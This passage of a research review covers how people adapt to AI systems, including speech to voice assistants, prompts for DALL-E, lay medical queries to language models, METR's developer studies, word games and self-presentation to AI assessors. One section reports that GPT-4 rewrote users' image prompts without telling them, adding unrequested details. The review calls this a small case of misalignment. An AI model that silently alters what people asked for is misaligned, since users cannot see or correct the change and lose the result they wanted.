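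*Speech Rate Adjustments in Conversations With an Amazon Alexa Socialbot* (2021) tested whether people slow down after a machine makes real errors. Thirty-five people chatted with an experimental Alexa program about films, books and animals for about 12 minutes. The program made about seven mistakes per conversation, such as starting to talk about sports when the user had mentioned television. The researchers expected people to slow down because a 2008 experiment by Stent and colleagues had found that people kept speaking with exaggerated clarity for several turns after an error. But speech was no slower in the four turns after an error than in the four turns before it.

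The study also reports that people spoke more slowly to Alexa than in a baseline recording, but this finding is weaker. For the baseline, participants spoke a stock phrase to test the sound, whereas in the conversation they had to think of what to say, which slows speech. The 17 people tested in the laboratory slowed from 4.17 to 2.93 syllables per second, while the 18 tested at home slowed only from 3.13 to 3.07. The two groups spoke to Alexa at nearly the same speed, so most of the difference between them was in the baseline.

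Cohn and Mengesha (2024), in *African American English speakers’ pitch variation and rate adjustments*, studied speakers of African American English, a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. Speech recognisers tend to make more errors with it, partly because developers have trained them on too little of it. In 153 recordings, the 19 participants, all Black adults who had had problems with voice technology, asked the same questions as if to a voice assistant, to a friend or relative, and to a stranger. They spoke more slowly to the imagined assistant and varied their pitch less. Those who reported frequent recognition errors didn't adjust differently from those who reported fewer.

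In *Machine Listening* (2024), AIP Publishing's news release about the study, Cohn describes this as a set "mode" that people use to be understood. The design partly supports her, because speakers addressing an imaginary assistant had no voice to imitate and no mistake to correct, so the change must have come from their expectations. However, people don't speak to imagined listeners exactly as they do to real ones. With only 19 participants, all of whom had had problems, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of past errors. It also had no comparison group of white speakers, so it can't show whether Black speakers adjust more than others. A diary study of Black users gives a better idea of the burden of adjusting.

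People in these studies spoke more slowly to machines, but the findings on pitch differ. Cohn and Zellou's participants varied their pitch more when speaking to Alexa, while the 19 Black adults varied theirs less when speaking to the imagined assistant. If people do have a set way of speaking to machines, these studies support including slower speech in it, but not a particular change in pitch.

*Robot speech*, a review of how children and robots talk to each other, concludes that people adjust their speech more for less capable robots. *Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution* (Oviatt, Levow and colleagues, 1998) describes a similar pattern in the team's earlier experiments with simulated systems. When the system made errors on 6.5% of utterances, people mainly changed the timing of their speech. When the error rate was 20%, they also pronounced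 consonants more distinctly and changed their intonation.

People can also aim a correction at a particular sound. In *Talker adjustment to perceived communication errors*, a computer gave fake guesses at the words participants had said. American speakers often pronounce the "t" in "petal" almost like a "d", and if the computer guessed "pedal", they tended to repeat the word with a crisp "t". *Speech Enhancement Patterns in Human-Robot Interaction* (Kudera, Zahner-Ritter and colleagues, 2023) found almost no such correction when 41 German speakers taught words to a robot in German and English. When the robot asked for clarification, the speakers lengthened their stressed vowels by only about a thousandth of a second and didn't reliably change the vowels' quality. The researchers suggest that people thought a learning robot needed to hear the same pronunciation twice. But the instructions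 had told participants to speak clearly from the start, which left them less room to become clearer.

People probably adopt a slower manner before anything has gone wrong, and sometimes correct particular misunderstandings much as they would with a person. The first habit complicates the example of the two recognisers, in which dialect speakers stop changing their speech once a recogniser understands them. If they slow down for any machine, they will still make some of that effort after the fault is fixed. A log will also contain little ordinary speech, even from people the software has never misunderstood.

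None of these experiments can show how long the habit lasts. Most used a single short session, and many of the participants were Californian students. In the staged experiments, the machine made errors on a fixed schedule regardless of how well people spoke, so participants could not discover that a normal voice would have worked just as well. To find out whether people relax once a system understands them, researchers would have to follow them for weeks as they used a recogniser that really improved.

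### Composing a command in a second language

Much of the work of talking to an assistant is deciding what to say, which people don't have to do when they read a sentence from a screen. Wu, Porcheron and colleagues (2022) studied how people make this decision in *Comparing Command Construction in Native and Non-Native Speaker IPA Interaction*. They gave 16 native English speakers and 16 native Mandarin speakers 12 errands to carry out in English with Google Assistant, half on a phone and half on a smart speaker. The errands included setting an alarm and asking for the weather. The researchers presented each errand as a set of pictures to avoid suggesting any wording.

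Both groups paused in the middle of commands when unsure how to continue, repeated themselves when the assistant didn't respond, and over-articulated. The Mandarin speakers also struggled to find words and sentence structures, and sometimes the device stopped listening before they had finished. Some rehearsed a command aloud before addressing the assistant or broke a task into several simpler commands, and some mixed Mandarin into their English.

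This was a close analysis of selected exchanges, so it shows what kinds of effort people make but not how common each kind is. Still, it identifies a burden that measurements of speed and pitch would miss. If a speaker rehearsed a command several times, the assistant would receive only the final version, and a log of successful requests might make that speaker look fluent. Slowing down can also be risky, since the device may treat a long pause as the end of the command.

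### Does speaking carefully help?

In the 1990s, researchers thought that over-articulating after a recognition error led to more errors. Oviatt and colleagues described a possible "cycle of recognition failure". Recognisers of the time matched speech against stored patterns, which developers had built from recordings of people who had no errors to correct. When a recogniser made a mistake, the user repeated the words with more and longer pauses and more distinct consonants, which took the speech further from the stored patterns and made another mistake more likely. Oviatt and colleagues used a simulated recogniser, so their experiment measured how people's speech changed, and they relied on earlier work for the link to recognition errors. Levow (1998) likewise concluded in *Characterizing and Recognizing Spoken Corrections in Human-Computer Dialog* that users' attempts to speak more clearly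 after errors reduced accuracy.

A later test suggested that the harm was smaller and depended on the software. In *Speech and Speech Recognition during Dictation Corrections*, Vertanen (2006) had 24 people read sentences to what they believed was a dictation program. They read each sentence once knowing that nothing was transcribing it, and again believing that the program was. The second readings were 18% longer on average and noticeably over-articulated, even though the program hadn't yet made an error on that sentence.

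Vertanen then ran the recordings through three real recognisers. Word error rate is the number of words wrongly inserted, dropped or replaced, divided by the number spoken. It fell from 22.5% to 18.5% with Dragon, a commercial dictation program, barely changed with Microsoft's recogniser, and fell by one percentage point with a research system. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because people were reading each sentence for the second time. When Vertanen compared normal and over-articulated versions of the same words from the same person, Dragon did slightly better on the over-articulated ones and the other two did slightly worse. All three made more errors when people repeated only the misheard word or phrase, partly because they no longer had the rest of the sentence as context.

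Recognisers have changed greatly since then, and the recent evidence is mixed. Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on computer-generated sentences containing easily confused words such as "pill" and "peel". Slowing the whole sentence reduced Whisper's errors on those words from 21.4% to 16.4%. But the faster version used for comparison lasted only three-quarters as long as the synthesiser's standard speech, so part of the gain may come from avoiding hurried speech. Stretching every sound also doesn't reproduce everything people do when they try to speak clearly.

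The same sentences showed that people are poor judges of what makes speech clear. French listeners rated slowed speech as easier to understand, but slowing the whole sentence raised their error rate on words like "pill" from 17% to 30%. A speaker who slows down for a machine may be relying on a similarly mistaken intuition, even when slowing down helps.

Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, trained a small speech recogniser for Uneme, an endangered Nigerian language, on natural speech such as stories and interviews. They then tested it on similar speech and on slow, careful, word-by-word readings. It got 46% of characters wrong in the natural speech and 84% in the readings. The readings came from a single speaker who wasn't in the other recordings, so some of the difference may be due to that person's voice. The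 recogniser also got almost every word wrong even in natural speech. Chen and colleagues' main explanation, which is close to Oviatt's, is that the slow readings were unlike anything in the training data.

If that explanation is right, whether careful speech helps depends on the speech used to train the software. A recogniser trained on people talking carefully to machines should cope well with careful speech but might do worse with natural speech. Speaking speed alone is a poor predictor of accuracy. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) found no consistent relationship between speed and accuracy across its sample, although the two fastest speakers had the most recognition errors.

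No study seems to have directly tested human over-articulation on the latest conversational voice models. Such a test would be fairly simple, because experiments like Cohn and colleagues' already produce recordings of the same person saying the same sentence to a human and to a device. Running both versions through the same recogniser would show how many errors the adjustment prevents, and so how much of the software's weakness it hides.

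The effect of over-articulation would probably vary between products. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven live transcription systems on normal and whispered dictation. On normal speech in a quiet room, Zoom's system and one of OpenAI's had word error rates of 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered speech the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, a gap that arose mostly because Zoom's system left words out. These figures come from one speaker, but in recordings of 107 other people, four of the systems lost between 7% and 31% of whispered words, while six lost under 2%. Whispering isn't over-articulation, but the results show that systems with similar scores on ordinary speech can perform very differently when people change how they speak.

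## Experiments that separate the model's contribution from the user's

A good result from an AI system depends partly on the system and partly on how the person used it. Running recordings of the same sentence, spoken normally and carefully, through one speech recogniser would separate the two. Researchers have done something similar with written prompts, and have tried to separate them in medical advice, programming and language games.

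### Replaying old prompts on a new model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes a December 2023 experiment in which 1,893 people each tried to reproduce a target image by writing prompts for an image generator. Everyone had to make at least ten attempts in 25 minutes, and the best fifth earned three times the basic pay. The researchers randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which the language model GPT-4 rewrote their prompts, and didn't tell them which they were using. Software scored how closely the images resembled the target, averaging over ten images per prompt because the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

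People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, so the better images might have come from the model, the prompts or both. To find out, the researchers ran the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, and the other way round. Let Q(a, b) be the average similarity when DALL-E a makes the images from prompts that people wrote for DALL-E b. The total gain then splits into two parts:

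Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 2) = [Q(3, 2) − Q(2, 2)] + [Q(3, 3) − Q(3, 2)]

The first bracket is the model effect, the gain from the new model when the prompts stay the same. The second is the prompting effect, the gain from people writing differently for the new model. The total gain was 0.0164 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model effect was 0.0084, or 51% of that, and the prompting effect was the other 49% or so.

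| Gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 with its own prompts | Images by DALL-E 2 | Images by DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

The even split depends on the order of the two steps. On DALL-E 2, the prompts written for DALL-E 3 raised similarity by only 0.0020, which could easily be chance. If the same four averages are used but the prompt change is counted before the model change, the prompts account for about 12% of the gain and the model for 88%. More than a third of the gain required both the new model and the new prompts. Jahani and colleagues' order suits the practical question of how much people lose if they keep writing in the old way after an upgrade.

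The split is also imprecise. Judging from the reported significance level, the prompting effect could plausibly be anything from about 0.001 to 0.015. Each participant used only one model, so the results can't show how long someone used to DALL-E 2 would take to change their habits after an upgrade.

People wrote longer prompts for DALL-E 3 than for DALL-E 2 because it could use the detail, and the difference grew as they went on. Most of this adaptation therefore probably wasn't compensation for a model's limits. Users of DALL-E 2 may have adapted to its limits by leaving out details it would have ignored. If so, anyone reading a log of their prompts would underestimate how much they cared about those details.

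A better AI model could in principle lead users to put in more effort or less. In the researchers' mathematical model, a picture's quality is 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the AI model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the user's effort, and each unit of effort reduces the user's payoff by k. The researchers write that a more capable model encourages more effort, but their formula for the best amount of effort, ln(θs/k)/(θs), rises with θ only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k. Above that point, a better model lowers the best amount of effort. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, for example, doubling θ from 0.5 to 1 lowers it from 3.2 to 2.3. The longer prompts suggest that effort went up in this experiment, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will elsewhere.

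Weaker performers gained more from the better model than stronger ones did, but there was no clear difference in how much the two groups gained from changing their prompts. Adapting therefore didn't seem to be a skill that only experts had in this task.

### When software rewrites the prompt

In this experiment, GPT-4 rewrote some users' prompts, which could perhaps save people from having to learn how to phrase them. The rewriting removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3 (confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added unrequested details or slightly changed the meaning. The harm may have been even greater, because GPT-4 still did a little rewriting in the set-up that was meant to leave prompts alone.

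The rewriting step steered the results towards attractive, detailed pictures, while the participants wanted an exact copy. This was a small case of misalignment, and it was hard for users to spot because the software changed their words without notifying them. Judges asked to choose the best-looking pictures might have preferred the ones made from rewritten prompts. The target image revealed the problem because the pictures could be compared with it regardless of anyone's taste. Someone with only a vague picture in mind might welcome the added detail.

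DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 are old models now, and no one seems to have repeated the replay with the image generators of 2026. A newer one might handle a clumsy request better, or make use of even more detail. The percentages come from one upgrade and one task, but the method would work for any system that accepts a stored prompt.

### Please, threats and tips

Some popular prompting habits don't seem to address any real limit of the models. People say "please" to chatbots, promise them tips or threaten them because they believe the answers will improve. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2025 that models tend to do better when people threaten them.

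That year Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested these habits in their *Prompting Science Reports* by asking models the same difficult multiple-choice questions many times in different wordings. Politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others. Threats and offers of tips generally made no significant difference to the overall score, but they also changed the results on individual questions in ways that were hard to predict.

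Someone could easily come to believe in such a trick. Suppose a model gets a certain question right 60% of the time, however the user words it. If a user promises a tip only after a wrong answer, the next answer will still be right 60% of the time, and the promise will seem to have worked. To discover that it does nothing, the user would also have to repeat the question without the promise, and few people have a reason to do that.

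People with these habits are like the simulated loan applicants who changed their details to suit a rule they had guessed wrongly. The habits take little effort, and many people are polite to chatbots for other reasons. But they show that researchers can't assume a system has a fault just because its users have a workaround. The tests measured accuracy on exam-style questions, so they don't rule out an effect on the tone or length of an ordinary answer.

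### A medical model alone, and with a patient

Image prompts are easy to replay because each one is self-contained, but in a conversation, what a person writes next depends on the last answer. For conversations, researchers can instead compare a model working alone with people using the same model.

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, separated the model's contribution from the user's in an experiment with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally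 use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

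The transcripts show roughly where accuracy was lost. Across the three models, about 69% of conversations mentioned a relevant condition. Some 26 percentage points had therefore been lost by that stage, because people left out symptoms or the model misread what they wrote. About 34 more were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were right, and people were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

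Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message lacked information the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answers could be. In an extreme case from the wider set of conversations, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

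Most of these people either did not try to compensate for the models' weaknesses or did not succeed. They would have had to know which symptoms mattered, which a doctor finds out by asking. The 94.9% is therefore partly due to the doctors who wrote the scenarios, who had already chosen the relevant facts and set them out clearly. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's unsorted problem and a case put into words. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors reached the final diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history alone in 66 cases.

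Even the participants in the British study started from a doctor's description. Real patients have to describe their symptoms in their own words while ill and perhaps frightened. But they also know things about their symptoms that no written scenario includes.

Simulated patients were a poor guide to how people would perform. The researchers had a language model play each patient and ask another model for help. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they found different scenarios hard. Scores on medical exam questions were no better a guide. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

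People with medical training may get much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without one. Training probably helped the students judge the model's suggestions, but the cases and the task also differed from those in the British study, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

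The models in the British study date from 2024, and current ones would presumably do better alone. Whether their users would also do better depends on how well the models prompt users for missing symptoms and make clear which suggestion matters most. A higher score on complete written cases is not evidence of either ability.

### An improvement that makes users worse off

People also learn which of a system's answers to trust, but an update can make what they have learned wrong. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, which describes research from 2019, gives the example of a doctor who has found a diagnosis model most helpful with her older patients. An update raises the model's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces new mistakes with older patients. She doesn't know this and keeps trusting the model where it has become worse.

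As an invented example, suppose a fifth of the doctor's patients are older. The original model is right about 99% of older patients and 94% of the others, or 95% overall. The updated model is right about 90% of older patients and 100% of the others, or 98% overall. Both before and after the update, the doctor accepts the model's answer for older patients and investigates the others herself, getting 98% of them right. Together, she and the model go from being right in 98.2% of cases to 96.4%, even though the model has improved.

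In one experiment from this research, people worked with an AI system over many rounds and learned when to rely on it. In round 75 the researchers updated the system in a way that contradicted what people had learned, and the person and system together performed worse. Microsoft's account suggests training the new version with a penalty for new errors, meaning mistakes on cases that the previous version got right. In some of the researchers' tests, this made updates more compatible with the previous version, with little loss of accuracy. Where the loss would be too great, developers would have to explain to users what had changed.

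A penalty on new errors still lets developers correct old ones. If they do so without telling anyone, users may keep double-checking answers that no longer need it, which wastes effort but does much less damage than trusting a wrong answer. Similarly, the image experiment suggests that someone who kept writing prompts suited to DALL-E 2 after an upgrade would miss about half of the possible gain but still get better pictures than before.

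A developer would miss the doctor's problem if they only tested the new model against the old one, or if they tested it on new users, who have no old habits to unlearn. The people who adapted best to the previous version are most at risk.

### Developers who kept tasks back

People adapt by choosing different tasks as well as different words. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programming. In its first study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI.

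Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed that it had saved 20%. Any study that relies on people's own estimates, including their estimates of how much work it takes to adapt, could be wrong in the same way.

METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

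| Study and developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect. But METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it.

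Leaving out a few such tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours without AI and 5% less with it, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 87.5, a saving of about 20%. If the developer leaves the 20-hour task out of the study, the measured saving will be 5%.

The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say exactly how long a task had taken.

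A later analysis of the same data partly supports METR's view of the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can partly tell where AI will help, the tasks they hold back are likely to be ones where it helps more than average. How much more is unknown, because nobody measured those tasks.

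METR next surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI, between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One likely reason for the gap is that people take on less important tasks because AI has made them quick. A researcher might, for example, build an interactive display of some data that would once have taken too long to be worth making.

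The research group Epoch AI similarly points out that estimates of how long AI-assisted work would have taken by hand give an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. The time saved depends on which set of tasks is used for the comparison, just as the credit for the DALL-E images depended on which step came first. The tasks people chose before they had AI leave out its new uses, while the tasks they choose now include many that nobody would have done by hand.

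The survey's figures may well be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and in the first experiment developers had overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. In both the survey and the second experiment, though, people had reorganised their work around AI, and a measurement that ignores this could be too low or too high.

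### Games for a person and a model

Language games give researchers more control, because both players have the same simple goal and every move is recorded. *Human Alignment* (Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which two players each write a word at the same time, see each other's word, and try to reach the same word in as few rounds as possible without repeating any. Twenty British participants played with other people and with GPT-4o. The researchers sometimes labelled the human partner as an AI and the AI as a human.

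Successful games took an average of 8.4 rounds with GPT-4o and 6.4 with a person. When playing GPT-4o, people chose words less closely related to their partner's previous word. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that players noticed the model choosing words close to theirs, and so did not try to match its words in return. How the partner was labelled made no detectable difference, so people seem to have adapted to how their partner behaved rather than to what they thought it was.

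That differs from the speech experiments, in which people slowed down for a machine before it had done anything wrong. But with only 20 participants, the word game could easily have missed a modest effect of the label. Its players could also quickly see how their partner behaved, which people speaking to an imaginary assistant can't do.

Longer games show whether the two sides develop a shared vocabulary. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. One player described a figure and the other tried to pick it out of a grid. They swapped roles over 50 rounds, and each figure came up five times. The 109 participants played with another person or with OpenAI's GPT-5, without being told which.

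Pairs of people were right 81% of the time at first and 93% by the end, and their descriptions shrank from 20 words to six as they settled on names such as "the ice skater". Two copies of GPT-5 improved from 56% to 99%, though they still used 56 words per description. Mixed pairs of a person and the model began at 54% and reached only about 70%, with descriptions of around 30 words. People wrote more to the model than to other people, but the mixed pairs were still less accurate.

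Part of the problem was that the model described figures by their geometry, while people compared them to dancers and skaters. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use brief comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. Mixed pairs then wrote about as briefly as human pairs and became somewhat more accurate, but were still clearly less accurate than human pairs. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners also need to interpret the figures in similar ways. A developer who tested the model only with copies of itself would have missed this problem, because those pairs were 99% accurate.

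In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), however, people and language models learned an artificial vocabulary and used it successfully together in a similar kind of game. Their final vocabulary was more like those of human pairs than those of model pairs, which suggests that the models did much of the adapting. Both sides began with the same unfamiliar words, whereas the tangram players had to make up their own.

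Models also adapt a good deal in real conversations, at least in style. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) used a large collection of chatbot conversations to measure how much each side picks up the other's types of word, such as prepositions and negations. People adjusted to the chatbots about as much as people adjust to one another, while the chatbots adjusted about twice as much as their users did. But picking up someone's style is different from understanding them. In the tangram game, people reused more of an earlier description if it had worked, but GPT-5 didn't reliably do this when describing figures to a person.

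When both players adapt at once, it is hard to tell which one caused an improvement. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) solved this by pairing people and models with simple programs whose rules the researchers had written. The task came from The Mind, a card game in which two players must put down their numbered cards in ascending order without communicating. The only clue is time, since a partner who waits a long time probably holds a high card.

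The strongest models did as well as the 150 human participants or better, but people adapted more consistently to their partners. With one type of program, people mistimed 18.8% of cards in the first third of the game and 12.6% in the last third. With another, the rate fell from 14.6% to 10.7%. The programs' errors hardly changed, so the improvement came from the people. The error rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stayed at about 9.5% with the first program and fell from 10.0% to 7.2% with the second. The comparison is a little unfair because the model made fewer mistakes from the start, so it had less room to improve.

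Yang and colleagues didn't pair people with models. But if the pattern holds in mixed teams, people would do most of the adjusting, and a team's rising success would partly reflect the people's learning. A developer who looked only at the team's score could easily mistake this learning for an improvement in the model.

### What a test has to hold fixed

A test for faults that users compensate for has to keep the system and the person's goal the same and vary only the adaptation. A researcher could record people's first request before they have seen any output, let them revise it until they succeed, and then run the first and last versions many times on the same system. The difference in output quality is what people added by adapting. In the earlier example of two speech recognisers, this test would reveal the 25 percentage points of error missing from model A's log.

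People's first requests may already contain old habits, such as slow speech or keywords. Asking participants to make the same request to another person would give a more natural version for comparison. The researcher also has to convey the goal without supplying the words. A target image does this well, as did the pictures in the study of people giving commands to Google Assistant, but participants can copy the wording of a written medical scenario.

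Replaying a user's messages doesn't work for a whole conversation, because a different answer would have led the person to write something else. Researchers need real people to do the same tasks with each version of the system. Some should be new to the system and others used to the previous version, because only the experienced users can show what an update breaks. Records of how experienced users do with a chatbot can't replace this experiment, because they don't separate what people have learned from differences in who they are and what they ask for.

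The standard for success also has to stay the same. The target image and the doctors' lists of conditions were suitable because the researchers set them before anyone used the system, so success did not depend on users' approval.

Keeping the tasks fixed is harder. The developers in METR's study had to describe each task before learning whether they could use AI for it, but they could still withhold a task if they didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. Assigned tasks would stop people from holding any back, but might not resemble the work they would choose. They also wouldn't undo adjustments people have already made, such as reorganising code to suit AI agents.

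Even when all of this stays fixed, comparing final quality isn't enough, because two systems may produce equally good images, one after a single prompt and the other after ten.

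## Writing and self-presentation for automated readers

People writing prompts for an image generator can see each result within moments, but a job applicant usually sees only an acceptance or a rejection, perhaps weeks later and without reasons. Anyone who writes for an automated assessor therefore has to guess what will score well.

### Describing oneself to an AI

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them.

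In their pilot study, the researchers advertised a real event-planning job twice on the freelancing site Upwork, saying once that an AI would assess the applications and once that a human would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 148 who applied to the AI-assessed job averaged 4.41, and the 130 who applied to the other averaged 4.02. The difference was only just statistically significant. The researchers also couldn't guarantee random assignment, since they invited different freelancers to each job and most of them never applied. People who dislike AI may have ignored the AI-assessed job.

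Study 1 randomly assigned 513 people to imagine applying to a fictitious college where either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. They then rated statements about their approach on seven-point scales. The researchers said nothing about the task, so participants had no reason to think that analysis would suit it better than intuition. Those facing the AI rated themselves higher on analytical thinking than those facing a person did (6.00 against 5.59) and lower on intuition (4.20 against 4.82). The standardised effects (the difference in averages divided by the spread of individual answers) were 0.44 and −0.43, which is usually considered small to medium.

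Rating oneself highly on a scale takes no effort and requires no trade-off. From Study 4 onwards, participants instead had to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, in order to get into a real pool of paid research participants. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to a score between 10 (the top four places) and 26 (the bottom four). Among the 1,789 people in Study 4, the median score was 16 when an algorithm assessed them and 18 when a person did. This effect was weaker than in Study 1, but people had to play down their intuitive qualities to produce it.

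### A limit that people suppose

Goergen and colleagues think the cause is a belief that AI gives weight to analysis and can make little use of feelings or intuition. In Study 1, people rated the AI's emphasis on analytical attributes at 5.79 out of 7 and the human's at 4.19, a much larger gap than in how they described themselves. In two further experiments, the researchers tried to change this belief.

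In Study 5a, some participants first had to write down reasons why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, which removed the shift towards analytical attributes. In Study 5b, some read that it was a mistake to think algorithms couldn't process emotions and intuition, and wrote down a reason why an algorithm might focus on them. This exercise reversed the shift.

| Median score (lower means more analytical) | Human assessor | AI assessor | AI assessor, after the exercise |
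|---|---|---|---|
| Study 5a: question your expectations | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Study 5b: consider that AI may value intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |

The second exercise strongly suggested how to respond, and some participants may simply have followed the suggestion. But strategic behaviour works the same way, since people who hear that an assessor values intuition have a reason to show more of it. Because the assessor stayed the same and only people's ideas about it changed, these experiments are good evidence that such beliefs affect behaviour.

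Participants were therefore adapting to a limit they assumed the AI had. They knew almost nothing about the particular AI, and an AI assessor could well be designed to look for warmth or intuition, so they had to guess, like the simulated loan applicants. General knowledge of AI didn't seem to help. In Study 2, which used a representative American sample, people who scored higher on an AI literacy test shifted their self-presentation about as much as everyone else.

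The belief may also give employers a less accurate picture of traits other than analytical thinking. In an exploratory part of Study 3, people facing an AI described themselves as less creative, less inclined to take risks, less attentive to ethical and social considerations and less willing to put in effort. Even an AI that could recognise these qualities perfectly would miss them in applicants who chose not to mention them.

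### Applicants have always tailored themselves

People exaggerate how analytical they are for human assessors too, but a rough comparison in Study 3 suggests that they do so more for an AI. Participants who described their approach to tasks with no mention of assessment averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale. The average was 5.60 for those facing a human assessor and 5.85 for those facing an AI, so the increase over the baseline was more than twice as large with the AI (0.43 points instead of 0.18). The baseline may itself be inaccurate, because it is only what people say about themselves when nothing depends on it.

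If everyone exaggerates equally, the order of the candidates stays the same, so exaggeration does no harm when they compete for a fixed number of places. With a fixed pass mark, equal exaggeration changes how many people pass. Goergen and colleagues supposed that a job required an average analytical score above 6, and calculated that 27% of participants would be selected if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. They used this threshold only as an illustration, but other thresholds gave similar patterns. Some people would also cross it by chance, because they answer the same questions a little differently on different days.

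In Study 2, the exaggeration was also larger among younger people, and it could not be reliably detected above the age of about 62. An older applicant who describes herself the same way to any assessor could therefore lose her place to a younger one who has guessed what the AI scores highly.

Many employers say that AI only does the early screening and that a person makes the final decision. In Study 6, the median score under this arrangement was 19, compared with 18 for AI alone and 20 for a human alone. Telling applicants that a person would make the final decision reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

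Not telling applicants about AI may not stop them from adjusting their behaviour either. Before the main studies, the researchers surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had taken a game-based test from the recruitment company Equalture. The company hadn't said who or what assessed them, but most suspected an algorithm. Those who suspected it more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more, although the correlation was weak (0.12).

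### CVs for screening software

Applicants have good reason to write their CVs with software in mind. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports that 90% of US employers use AI to sort or rank applicants. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure but calls it alleged.

Stanford HAI's study followed 4 million applications to 150 employers that all used the same vendor's screening tool. People who applied for several of these jobs were more likely to be rejected from all of them than if each employer had decided independently. The researchers didn't find this pattern in a separate set of 83,000 applications to large firms. They didn't study the wording of CVs, but their result suggests why it might matter more than it used to. If one vendor's tool scores a way of writing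 poorly, the applicant can't count on the next employer to judge it differently, because that employer may use the same tool.

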